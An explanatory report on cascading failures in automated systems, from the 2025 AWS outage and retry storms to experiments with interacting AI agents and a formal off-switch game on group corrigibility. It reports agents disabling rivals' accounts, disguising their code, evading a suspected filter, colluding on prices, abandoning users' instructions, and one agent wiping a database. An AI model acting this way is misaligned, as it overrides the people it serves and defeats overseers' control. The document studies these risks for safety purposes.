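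Orders also have to pass through an exchange, which can refuse them. The United States has many exchanges, but they share data and common halt rules. The minute lost on CME's conference call in 2020 suggests the delay that can result when one venue is outside this system. Agents that act on the open internet don't have to pass through a comparable checkpoint that can refuse their actions.

Exchanges know which firm sent each order, and European firms must be able to trace each of their orders to a particular algorithm. An AI agent can be much harder to identify if it uses borrowed credentials or starts other agents.

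Finally, exchanges can cancel trades. On the day of the flash crash, they agreed to cancel more than 20,000. They let most of Knight's trades stand, and within a week Knight needed outside investors to rescue it.

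## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Cloud computing also relies on programs that act faster than the people in charge of them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies from clusters of data centres called regions. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's address-management software cut off a major database service in the Northern Virginia region, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. It interrupted Amazon's Prime streaming and took down the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

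The programs involved in the failure were conventional automation that followed fixed rules written by engineers, not AI agents. They still form a network in which one program's correct action can ruin another's, and the failure is unusually well documented. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives a timeline. Craig Howard, an engineer on the database team, later explained the failure in a conference talk, and Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

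### How two programs erased an address

The database service, DynamoDB, stores data for AWS's customers and for many of AWS's other services. A program reaches DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns a numeric address. DynamoDB's DNS entries change constantly because AWS adds machines and moves traffic between hundreds of load balancers, which distribute requests among servers.

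Two kinds of program kept the entries up to date. The Planner wrote plans that listed the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor then applied the latest plan to the directory. AWS ran three Enactors in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed.

Only one Enactor at a time could change a given address. If another was already at work, an Enactor waited and tried again. Normally they all had to wait about equally often, but that night one of them lost its turn several times in a row and fell far behind. The sequence then went as follows:

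1. The slow Enactor had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. It did not repeat the check, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address the result was out of date.
2. A second Enactor finished applying a much newer plan and started a clean-up, which deletes very old plans.
3. The slow Enactor replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, every numeric address under DynamoDB's main name disappeared.

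This is a race condition, an error that occurs only when events happen in a particular order. If the clean-up had run a little earlier or later, the old plan would probably have done no harm, because the Enactors were always installing newer ones.

The Enactors should also have replaced the empty entry quickly, but the system's rollback record prevented this. AWS had added the record so that staff could quickly return to the previous plan. Each update had to point the record at the plan that was active just before, and if that step failed, the whole update failed. Now there was no active plan to point to, so no Enactor could install anything.

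People therefore had to repair the entry by hand. Hundreds of alarms were going off, and engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of their repair tools depended on a working Enactor. Engineers identified the directory as the source at 12:38 a.m. and restored it at 2:25 a.m. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes, as their computers discarded stored copies of the empty entry.

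### How the fault spread to other services

By then the fault had reached EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, and it went on to affect load balancing.

| Service | Start of trouble | End of trouble | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB (database) | 11:48 p.m. | 2:40 a.m. | 2 h 52 min |
| EC2 (mainly launches of new virtual machines) | 11:48 p.m. | 1:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min |
| Network Load Balancer | 5:30 a.m. | 2:09 p.m. | 8 h 39 min |

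Virtual machines that were already running kept working. EC2 can launch new ones only on a physical server with a current "lease", which a management program renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue, and the program made no progress.

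AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back at 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault ended.

New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed to communicate. This disrupted the load balancers' health checks, which take a machine out of service when it fails a test. The checking system had begun using new machines before their settings arrived, so healthy equipment failed tests and then passed them a moment later. Machines kept going out of service and coming back. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which takes all of a load balancer's capacity in one location out of use. Some applications no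 longer had enough capacity for their traffic.

Engineers stopped the connection errors at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic failover. This safeguard had been removing working equipment in response to faulty measurements.

### How retries keep a system down

The lease program was in what engineers call a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its cause has gone. A common form is the retry storm, in which programs resend failed requests and so add to the load that made the requests fail.

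Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. It then stops for ten seconds. If the programs calling it simply wait, 8,000 requests pile up. The service has 200 requests a second of spare capacity, so it clears the backlog in 40 seconds.

Now suppose each caller gives up after two seconds and immediately resends its request. When the service returns, 8,000 callers are each sending a request every two seconds, which adds 4,000 requests a second to the 800 new ones. The service takes requests in order, and the queue holds far more than two seconds of work, so the service runs at full capacity answering only requests that the callers have already abandoned. Another 800 callers join every second, and the service can't recover until something reduces the load.

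A retry storm delayed recovery at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, on 17 August 2026. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, quotes the company's account that a bug in a widely used code editor raised traffic to one sign-in service from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. GitHub could not update the editor on everyone's computer during the outage, so its engineers blocked the requests and then let them back in gradually.

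The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the wait doubles after each failure, from one second to two, four and so on. Once the 8,000 callers in the example are waiting 32 seconds between attempts, they send an average of 250 requests a second instead of 4,000. But callers that failed together may retry at the same time. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022), a page of advice for engineers, therefore recommends jitter, a random variation in the wait.

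Even this isn't enough in the example, because new callers keep arriving and start with short waits. If each of the 800 new requests a second fails and is retried just once, the service receives 1,600 requests a second. A later version of *Control and limit retry calls* also recommends a maximum number of retries or a time limit. GitHub reports in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* that it is introducing retry budgets. These typically cap retries as a share of normal traffic. With a 10% budget, the service would receive at most 880 requests a second and would again answer in time about a minute after the fault ended.

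Waiting has its own risks. Repeated waits are what made Amazon's slow Enactor so late.

Retry rules also depend on the callers' software, which the service's owner may not control. A rate limit at the service itself avoids this problem. If the service in the example refuses new requests whenever 1,500 are already waiting, it answers every accepted request within a second and a half, before the caller gives up. The service refuses many callers, but it no longer wastes work. AWS said it would adopt this type of limit, based on queue length, for the system that distributes network settings.

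### Circuit breakers in software

Whereas a market halt stops all traders at once, a software circuit breaker usually stops one program from calling one failing service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes three states, named after the electrical device:

- **Closed:** requests go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
- **Open:** once failures pass a threshold within a set period, the breaker rejects requests immediately without sending them, and starts a timer.
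- **Half-open:** when the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few test requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

Suppose 200 programs each send 50 requests a second to a failed service, for a total of 10,000 a second. In one of Microsoft's software libraries, a circuit breaker blocks requests for five seconds by default. If each program uses this breaker and sends a single test request after each five-second block, the service receives only 40 requests a second while it recovers.

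The return to normal can go wrong, though. The tests may succeed only because there are so few of them. All 200 breakers then close within seconds of one another and send the full load to a service that may not be ready for it. Bringing traffic back in steps is safer.

Operators can also put a breaker in front of a shared service, where it limits everyone's traffic. GitHub lacked one on 26 August 2026, when a burst of events overloaded a database behind its automated jobs. Engineers had to limit the incoming work by hand, and at first they set the limit slightly too high to protect the database. The incident lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes. GitHub (2026) has promised to add an automatic breaker.

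Circuit breakers and retry rules could only have reduced the load on the recovering services, not restored DynamoDB's missing address.

### What Amazon changed

AWS first switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every region, since the same race condition could have occurred in any of them. This kill switch did little immediate harm, because the directory keeps its existing entries when no new plan arrives. Howard recommends designing systems that can freeze in this way. But the shutdown was not complete until 5:38 a.m., almost six hours after the outage began, and other regions were exposed until then.

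Engineers had a tested fix by 22 October. They installed it in one region on 24 October and in all regions by 28 October. Such a staged release limits the harm a bad change can do. If a company with 40 regions updates one first, a mistake that shows up immediately affects 2.5% of them. But a short trial can miss rare faults: one that occurs in a given region once a year on average has only about a 1% chance of appearing in four days. The race condition was rare in this sense, and it had entered the software through small changes to an originally correct design.

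AWS is also dividing DynamoDB into more of what it calls cells, separate copies of the service that each serve some of the customers. Parts of DynamoDB already worked this way in October, but address management did not, so one bad update cut off the whole region. With 20 equal cells, each with its own address management, the same error would have affected 5% of customers. The error could also happen in 20 places, so the average harm might not fall much, but a single outage would be far smaller.

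AWS's regions are also meant to be independent, but some users of its Redshift database worldwide could not log in for about an hour and a half because Redshift relied on a login service in Northern Virginia.

AWS said it would add a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

For example, a service might have ten machines that can each handle 100 requests a second, and receive 700 requests a second in total. If a faulty test marks four machines as broken and the system removes them all, the other six can handle only 600 requests a second, so they become overloaded and may start failing tests too. If the system can remove no more than two without a person's approval, eight remain and the service keeps running.

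When the test is right, the limit keeps two broken machines in service, and they receive a quarter of the requests until someone intervenes. But when many machines appear to fail at once, there is reason to doubt the test. If each machine is broken 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that exactly four of the ten are broken at once is about two in a million. A shared cause is much more likely, and that cause may well be the test.

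A similar limit might have contained a February 2026 failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. A clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that the job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, roughly a quarter of the blocks of that type, and caused a six-hour outage.

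### Would AI agents make such failures more likely?

Companies have begun giving AI agents some of the work that fixed automation does in these cases. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro, a manager at the network company Cisco, argues that this change will make outages like Amazon's more common. Fixed automation follows narrow rules, while agents weigh trade-offs and make judgement calls.

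In an example Vaccaro invented, a database slows down and one agent doubles its capacity. A second agent, which manages costs, mistakes the new capacity for waste and starts to remove it. A third sends more traffic to the database, which fails within two minutes. An agent that sees another's change cannot reliably tell whether the change was deliberate or a mistake, so agents may keep undoing one another's work. Fixed rules for capacity and cost could conflict in the same way. Vaccaro's division at Cisco has a commercial interest in the monitoring the article recommends.

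After the outage, AWS engineers built a mathematical model of the steps the Enactors could take and used it to check their fix. A comparable check is much harder for AI agents, because their use of judgement makes them less predictable. An engineer can list the actions an agent has permission to take, but not the circumstances in which it will take them.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) worries most that agents that have handled many faults successfully will meet one they cannot fix and make it worse by trying. The people called in late would have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had done since, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

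Gideon Lichfield takes the idea much further in *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), a Bloomberg column that the security expert Bruce Schneier reposted. He opens with a scenario he identifies as fiction, a "Great Agentic Cascade" in July 2028. A minor bug disables a cloud provider, and its customers' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and shut customers out. Companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and the power companies' agents impose blackouts. Self-driving cars block the roads, and investors' agents throw the markets into chaos.

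The first step is plausible, since traffic that moves away from a fault can overload the sites that receive it. This happened at GitHub on 6 August 2026, when a routine update briefly reduced capacity at one site and the extra traffic overloaded the others. The later steps are much more speculative.

There is also a serious case for using agents. Hochstein also cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must be complex enough to handle the range of situations it faces. The fixed health checks in October could not distinguish a broken machine from one still waiting for its network settings. An agent able to read the launch records might have noticed the difference, and it could also have read hundreds of alarms without getting tired.

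An Amazon team uses agents to investigate faults in its Kiro coding product. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a night-time alarm for which an agent produced a diagnosis in 13 minutes and 35 seconds. In another case, the problem had looked like a general shortage of capacity, but an agent traced 96.5% of the errors to two cells. These examples come from the team's account of its own product. The agents have read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and an engineer decides what to do. A shared record ensures that ten agents investigating the same incident report it only once.

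Amazon's experience after the October outage supports that caution. Engineers asked an AI tool, Amazon Q, to find the start of the failure in the system's logs. It narrowed the search considerably, but the event it picked came more than a minute after the failure began and was an effect of it. An engineer could correct the mistake, but an agent with permission to make repairs might have acted on it, much as Knight's staff did when they removed the wrong code in 2012.

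### Outages in 2026

As of early December 2026, no published account appears to establish that interacting AI agents caused an outage that year. Haranas attributes the year's major cloud failures mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

A run of American outages in November raised suspicions about AI. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, judged that they were probably unconnected. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reported that banks and the National Security Agency linked outages to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. Even if the banks and the agency are right, AI's findings prompted the rushed repairs, but no agents triggered one another.

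Other cases involved a single agent. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes a press report that Amazon's Kiro agent deleted and re-created a software environment in December 2025, interrupting a tool that customers use to track their costs. Amazon instead blamed a user's misconfigured access controls and said that any tool could have caused the same problem. Both accounts could be true, since an agent can delete only what its permissions allow.

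The strain on GitHub comes closest to a failure caused by many agents. Commits, or saved changes to code, doubled from 1.4 billion a month in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. In April, GitHub named software development by AI agents as the main reason it needed far more capacity. It described the outages of 6 and 17 August as capacity failures, so the agents' combined load probably contributed, even if each agent was doing ordinary work. But GitHub did not name agents as the cause of either outage, and heavy use of a shared service differs from agents reacting to one another.

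## Anthropic's experiments with agents in shared environments

No published account attributes an outage to AI agents triggering one another, so much of the evidence on how they interact comes from experiments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026, describes a varied set of these experiments. Every agent in the study ran on one of Anthropic's Claude language models. The oldest were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the most capable was Mythos 5, released in June 2026.

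### Working together

Cooperation between agents can be useful. The researchers gave 45 agents a machine each and a shared forum, and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Using the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models write. Agents working alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

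Within the directories assigned to the lone agents, the two methods performed about equally well. The overall figures make the group look about three times as productive per token, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside those directories. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so there is a good case for using both.

In that task, an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil other agents' work. Building a game is harder because the parts have to fit together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours on a text-based fantasy game, adding code through pull requests (proposals to change the shared code). In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged very few. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

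Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, largely by staying out of one another's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. If an agent wrote a fraction *w*ᵢ of file *i*, other agents wrote 1 − *w*ᵢ, and the agent's score is the weighted average

Σ*w*ᵢ(1 − *w*ᵢ) / Σ*w*ᵢ.

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores only 0.18, so a small edit to someone else's file adds little to the score of an agent that mostly works alone. Sonnet 5 was the only model to combine a fairly high score with a high share of merged proposals. Low scores can have a benefit, because keeping agents in separate files also limits how far one agent's error can spread.

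The games were poor with every model. Telling agents to take set roles, or to obey one agent named as chief executive, made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that this chief executive existed only as text in a prompt. It had no power to cancel another agent's work or manage its budget. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about central control with real authority.

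### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started work at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that set no subject, several agents in different runs gave their first story the same title.

Agents also made similar choices on larger projects. When the researchers asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. They settled on the same strategy and all betrayed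 at the same time, which lowered their total reward.

Two copies of a model differ only in their context (the text they have seen so far) and in the software around them. If those are alike too, the copies will tend to make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of making a particular error. On average ten agents will make it, however similar they are. If their errors are independent, the number almost never exceeds 30. If the agents are perfect copies in identical situations, there is a 99% chance that none of them makes the error and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. A backup that can absorb 50 failures is therefore more than enough for independent errors, but it can't handle all 1,000 agents failing together.

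Real agents fall somewhere in between. For *n* agents that each err with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]),

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' errors. With 1,000 agents and *p* = 1%, it is about 3 when *ρ* = 0, 32 when *ρ* = 0.1, and 99 when *ρ* = 1. Even a weak correlation makes large simultaneous failures much more likely, and a test of one agent can't reveal it.

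Using different models should help. If half the agents run on one model and half on another, and the two models fail independently, the chance that all 1,000 fail drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of losing at least half of them roughly doubles, to 1 in 50, so mixing models is worthwhile only if the network can survive losing half its agents. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents facing impossible tasks, found that members of mixed teams complemented one another in diagnosing problems and raising the alarm. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that an AI monitor should come from a different model family than the agents it watches. Otherwise, whatever leads the agents astray in a shared environment may affect the monitor too.

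Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. None of its experiments mixed models from different companies, so this is a forecast.

### The job queue

Identical choices do more damage when a resource is scarce. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon started background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs accepted. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests for each accepted job.

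Each agent may have had a good reason to do this. Suppose ten agents compete for places in a queue that picks at random from the requests it receives. If one agent doubles its requests and the others don't, it gets 2 of every 11 places instead of 1 of every 10. If all ten double their requests, each gets a tenth of the places again, but the system receives twice as many requests. Copies of one model are likely to start doing this at about the same time, so the advantage disappears immediately while the extra load remains. The result resembles the retry storms in the cloud outages, except that it can start without an initial fault.

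A rate limit is the obvious safeguard. One program polling 30 times a second sends 108,000 requests an hour, while a cap of one request every ten seconds would allow 360. A cap wouldn't add bandwidth, but it would remove the advantage of polling faster. The researchers did not report testing one. They suggested a central forum where agents could agree on shared practices, and said its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. The ray tracers and compilers give some reason to doubt that a forum would be enough, because those agents could communicate and still crowded into the same projects.

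### Fixing prices without a private channel

A forum also lets agents cooperate against everyone else. The researchers put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, an economic model in which sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest, so competition should push the price down towards cost. Every agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and had the goal of maximising its own profit.

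Agents given a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on explicit minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers then removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other because undercutting can earn them less over time. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit, charge 12 and split 300 customers equally, so each makes a profit of 200 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 11.99 wins all 300 customers and makes 597 that round. If the others then charge 10 from the next round on, everyone's profits fall to zero. Keeping the price at 12 would have earned the seller 600 over three rounds, so undercutting pays only if fewer than three rounds remain.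 With *n* sellers the break-even point is about *n* rounds, which makes collusion harder to sustain in a larger group. A public board makes it easier, since everyone can see a price cut as soon as it happens.

The sign of collusion is a price that stays above the competitive level. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers in full competition would also charge the same price, close to 10. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers and checked whether each model's written reasoning reflected what drove its prices. The model that did best on this check still kept prices above the competitive level in both markets, so reading an agent's reasoning is not enough to rule out collusion.

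*Institutional AI* (2026) cites work in which older, simple learning programs also reached above-competitive prices without communicating, depending on the timing of their moves and what they could observe. Those programs learned by competing in the market, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that agents built on language models need no costly training for a particular market. A shop could therefore start using one immediately.

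In real markets, firms will use different models and instructions, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion can survive that variety. Tests by Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated vending businesses, provide some evidence. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 competed for a simulated year with two models from other developers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and the models could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Mixing models didn't prevent attempts at price-fixing, although the deals were fragile. Opus 5 also noted that price-fixing might be illegal,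 but later moved towards it anyway.

Training probably also matters. Anthropic attributed earlier cartels in this simulation to business training and training to resist hostile agents, and Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training. It may have disappeared only in this simulation, since Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports price-fixing cartels in other simulations, in 4 of 12 runs with Opus 4.8 and 9 of 12 with Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Twelve runs each are too few to be sure that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 differ.

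### Believing too much and too little

Two further experiments by Anthropic tested how agents handle information from others. In one, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

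In the other experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups running on the other models chose correctly 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

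More sceptical agents would be better at resisting the liar, but a group of them would be more likely to dismiss the one member with the crucial fact. The second result also suggests that a vote among agents may be a poor check before an action, because their agreement is little evidence that they are right if they all share the same misleading information.

### Three agents and one program

In the study's main example of intent mismatch, the researchers told three agents to rewrite the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. The backend was written in the programming language Python, and one agent had to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. The agents were copies of the same model, and none knew about the others at first. The backend and each agent ran on separate machines. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs per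 model.

Each instruction was reasonable, since companies often move programs to another language, perhaps for speed or because their staff know it better. But the application had only one live backend, so installing the Rust version meant replacing the Go version. One agent could finish its task only if the other two failed. The contradiction is obvious, but only to someone who sees all three instructions.

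Each agent first noticed that something was interfering with its work. Every model tested soon treated this as deliberate sabotage and retaliated. Any defence by one agent looked like an attack to the other two, which gave them a reason to escalate. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, and disguised their own code as a system tool or as another agent's work. In one run, Mythos Preview wrote in its reasoning that locking out the others was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the backend unusable.

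Anthropic classified each ending as force, passivity, truce or not settled. The truces took different forms, with different consequences for the people who had instructed the agents.

| Ending | What the agents did | Consequence for the three users |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One locked the others out | One gets the rewrite; two lose without a say |
| Passivity | All but one stopped taking part | One gets the rewrite by default |
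| Truce by standing down | All stopped, and often asked for a person | Nobody has the rewrite yet, but people can choose |
| Truce by contest | All agreed to keep the fastest version | One gets the rewrite; agents made the choice |
| Not settled | The fight lasted the full four hours | Nobody gets a stable rewrite |

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports in its post *When Agents Fight* (2026) that 61% of the Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of the Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

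That 98% is less reassuring because it counts as truces some runs in which one agent first locked the others out and later lifted the lockout. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at coordinating and may use force sooner.

In some truces, agents also disregarded what users had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents proposed measuring the speed of each version and keeping the fastest. In its reasoning, the Rust agent predicted that Rust would probably win and warned against being seen to pick measures that favoured it. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat and abandoned their instructions. The users may have wanted Go or TypeScript for reasons other than speed, but nobody asked them. A monitor that checked only for fighting would have counted this as a success.

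### How often this happens outside the experiment

The researchers chose the contradictory tasks and gave the agents administrator rights, which let them disable one another's accounts. No outside control halted the conflict or called a person. These conditions make the experiment a stress test. With 120 runs per model, chance would shift the 98% by only a few points, but the figure covers only what happens after a conflict begins and doesn't measure how often conflicts begin. The company published the results as a blog post without code, so others can't easily repeat the runs.

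Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a similar fight, seen while the company monitored its own use of the model. Because of a faulty set-up, several agents working on mathematics problems sometimes started in the same directory, with shared files and rate limit. Many stopped one another's programs, and some launched decoys or disguised their own programs to avoid being stopped. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was reacting to words in their reasoning, and changed their vocabulary.

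These agents' goals were compatible, since solving one problem doesn't prevent anyone from solving another, but accidentally sharing a workspace was enough to cause the behaviour. Anthropic monitored most of its internal traffic but found only one instance, and it classed the behaviour as very rare. It may become more common as more companies run many agents in the same place.

### Which remedies the experiments tested

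Anthropic proposes giving agents an environment with pressures like those that keep people honest, such as a reputation to lose or a court to appeal to. It also proposes redesigning shared computer systems for users that can copy themselves. The company calls these open problems and tested neither remedy. Its experiments varied the model, the wording of prompts and the channels for communication. Newer models usually did better, prompts that assigned roles changed little, and closing the private channel did not stop agents from matching prices.

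*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends more conventional controls that agents can't rewrite: caps on resources, minimal permissions, rules for stopping and calling a person, and a final check by someone other than the agents. The study tested none of these, but their effects on the language conflict can be inferred. Without administrator rights, no agent could have disabled another's account, though all three might still have overwritten the backend. If only one agent had permission to install a new version, the system would have blocked the other two from doing so. A circuit breaker that paused all three after, say, the third overwrite in an hour would have worked without any understanding of the dispute.

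Comparing the agents' instructions before work starts would be even better, because it could prevent the conflict entirely. But the number of pairs to compare grows from 3 with three agents to 499,500 with 1,000, so it is more practical to compare only tasks that would change the same program or file.

Showing every agent all three instructions might just have led each to pick one without telling anyone. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave contradictory instructions to single agents, testing 14 openly available models and collecting nearly 1.9 million replies. Of the replies that followed one of two clashing instructions, at most 2.92% also mentioned the conflict or hedged. When both instructions were in a single message, the models usually followed the first. These models were probably weaker than the newest Claude versions, and a keyword search may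 have missed some warnings. But all 14 models had this weakness, so using a mixture of models might not fix it either.

Anderson explains that changing how developers train the models involves a trade-off. An agent trained to defer to others is less likely to start a fight but may drop its user's task or join in a group's misconduct. Training it to keep to its task reduces those risks but makes a fight more likely.

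## Whether safe agents make a safe team

Developers mostly train and test AI agents one at a time, which protects a team only if agents that are safe alone are also safe together. A mathematical result and three sets of experiments, all published in 2026, suggest that they often aren't, even when no agent is trying to do harm.

### The off-switch game

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as the off-switch game, in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The action is worth *u* to both the agent and the person, where *u* may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows *u*, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. In this game, the agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as either alternative.

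Waiting has a benefit, because the person usually blocks a harmful action, and a cost, because the person sometimes blocks a good one. In the model, the person approves with probability

π(*u*) = e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1),

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 1, an action worth 1 gets approval about 73% of the time. If the agent's estimate of *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, as Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. With σ = β = 1, it waits as long as μ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Beyond that, the person's mistakes cost more than the person's knowledge is worth.

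The paper then puts several agents under one person. They choose at the same time and cannot communicate. They all receive the same payoff but may have different beliefs about what it will be, and each knows the others' beliefs. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off.

The definition of corrigibility for a group uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for every agent to wait, and if in no equilibrium does an agent do better by acting or switching off than it would by waiting.

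### Why corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group

Everything depends on how the values of the actions combine. Suppose agent 1's action is worth *u*₁ alone, agent 2's is worth *u*₂ alone, and the two together are worth *u*₁ + *u*₂. If agent 2 acts while agent 1 waits, the person chooses between *u*₂ and *u*₁ + *u*₂. In the model only the difference affects the choice, and the difference is *u*₁. The person therefore approves agent 1's action exactly as often as if agent 2 were off. Agent 1 expects

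- E[*u*₂] + E[*u*₁] from acting,
- E[*u*₂] + E[π(*u*₁)*u*₁] from waiting, and
- E[*u*₂] from switching off.

The term E[*u*₂] appears in all three, so it can't change which is largest. The same cancellation occurs if agent 2 waits. So an agent that prefers to wait when alone still prefers to wait in a group of any size.

The cancellation fails when the values don't simply add up. If both actions together are worth *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂), what matters to agent 1 once agent 2 acts is the difference its own action makes,

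*z* = *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) − *u*₂.

Agent 1 waits only if its estimate of *z* stays within the limit. A test of agent 1 on its own measures *u*₁ instead.

A small bonus for acting together is enough to make a team of individually safe agents unsafe. Take σ = β = 1, and let both agents expect each action to be worth 0.4 on its own. Alone, each agent waits, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. Now suppose that doing both actions adds 0.15. Once one agent acts, the other's action is worth 0.55 on average, which is over the limit. Each agent's expected payoffs are as follows.

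| Agent's choice | If the other is off | If the other acts |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Wait | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0.40 |

Both agents acting is therefore an equilibrium, and the pair is not corrigible although each agent is.

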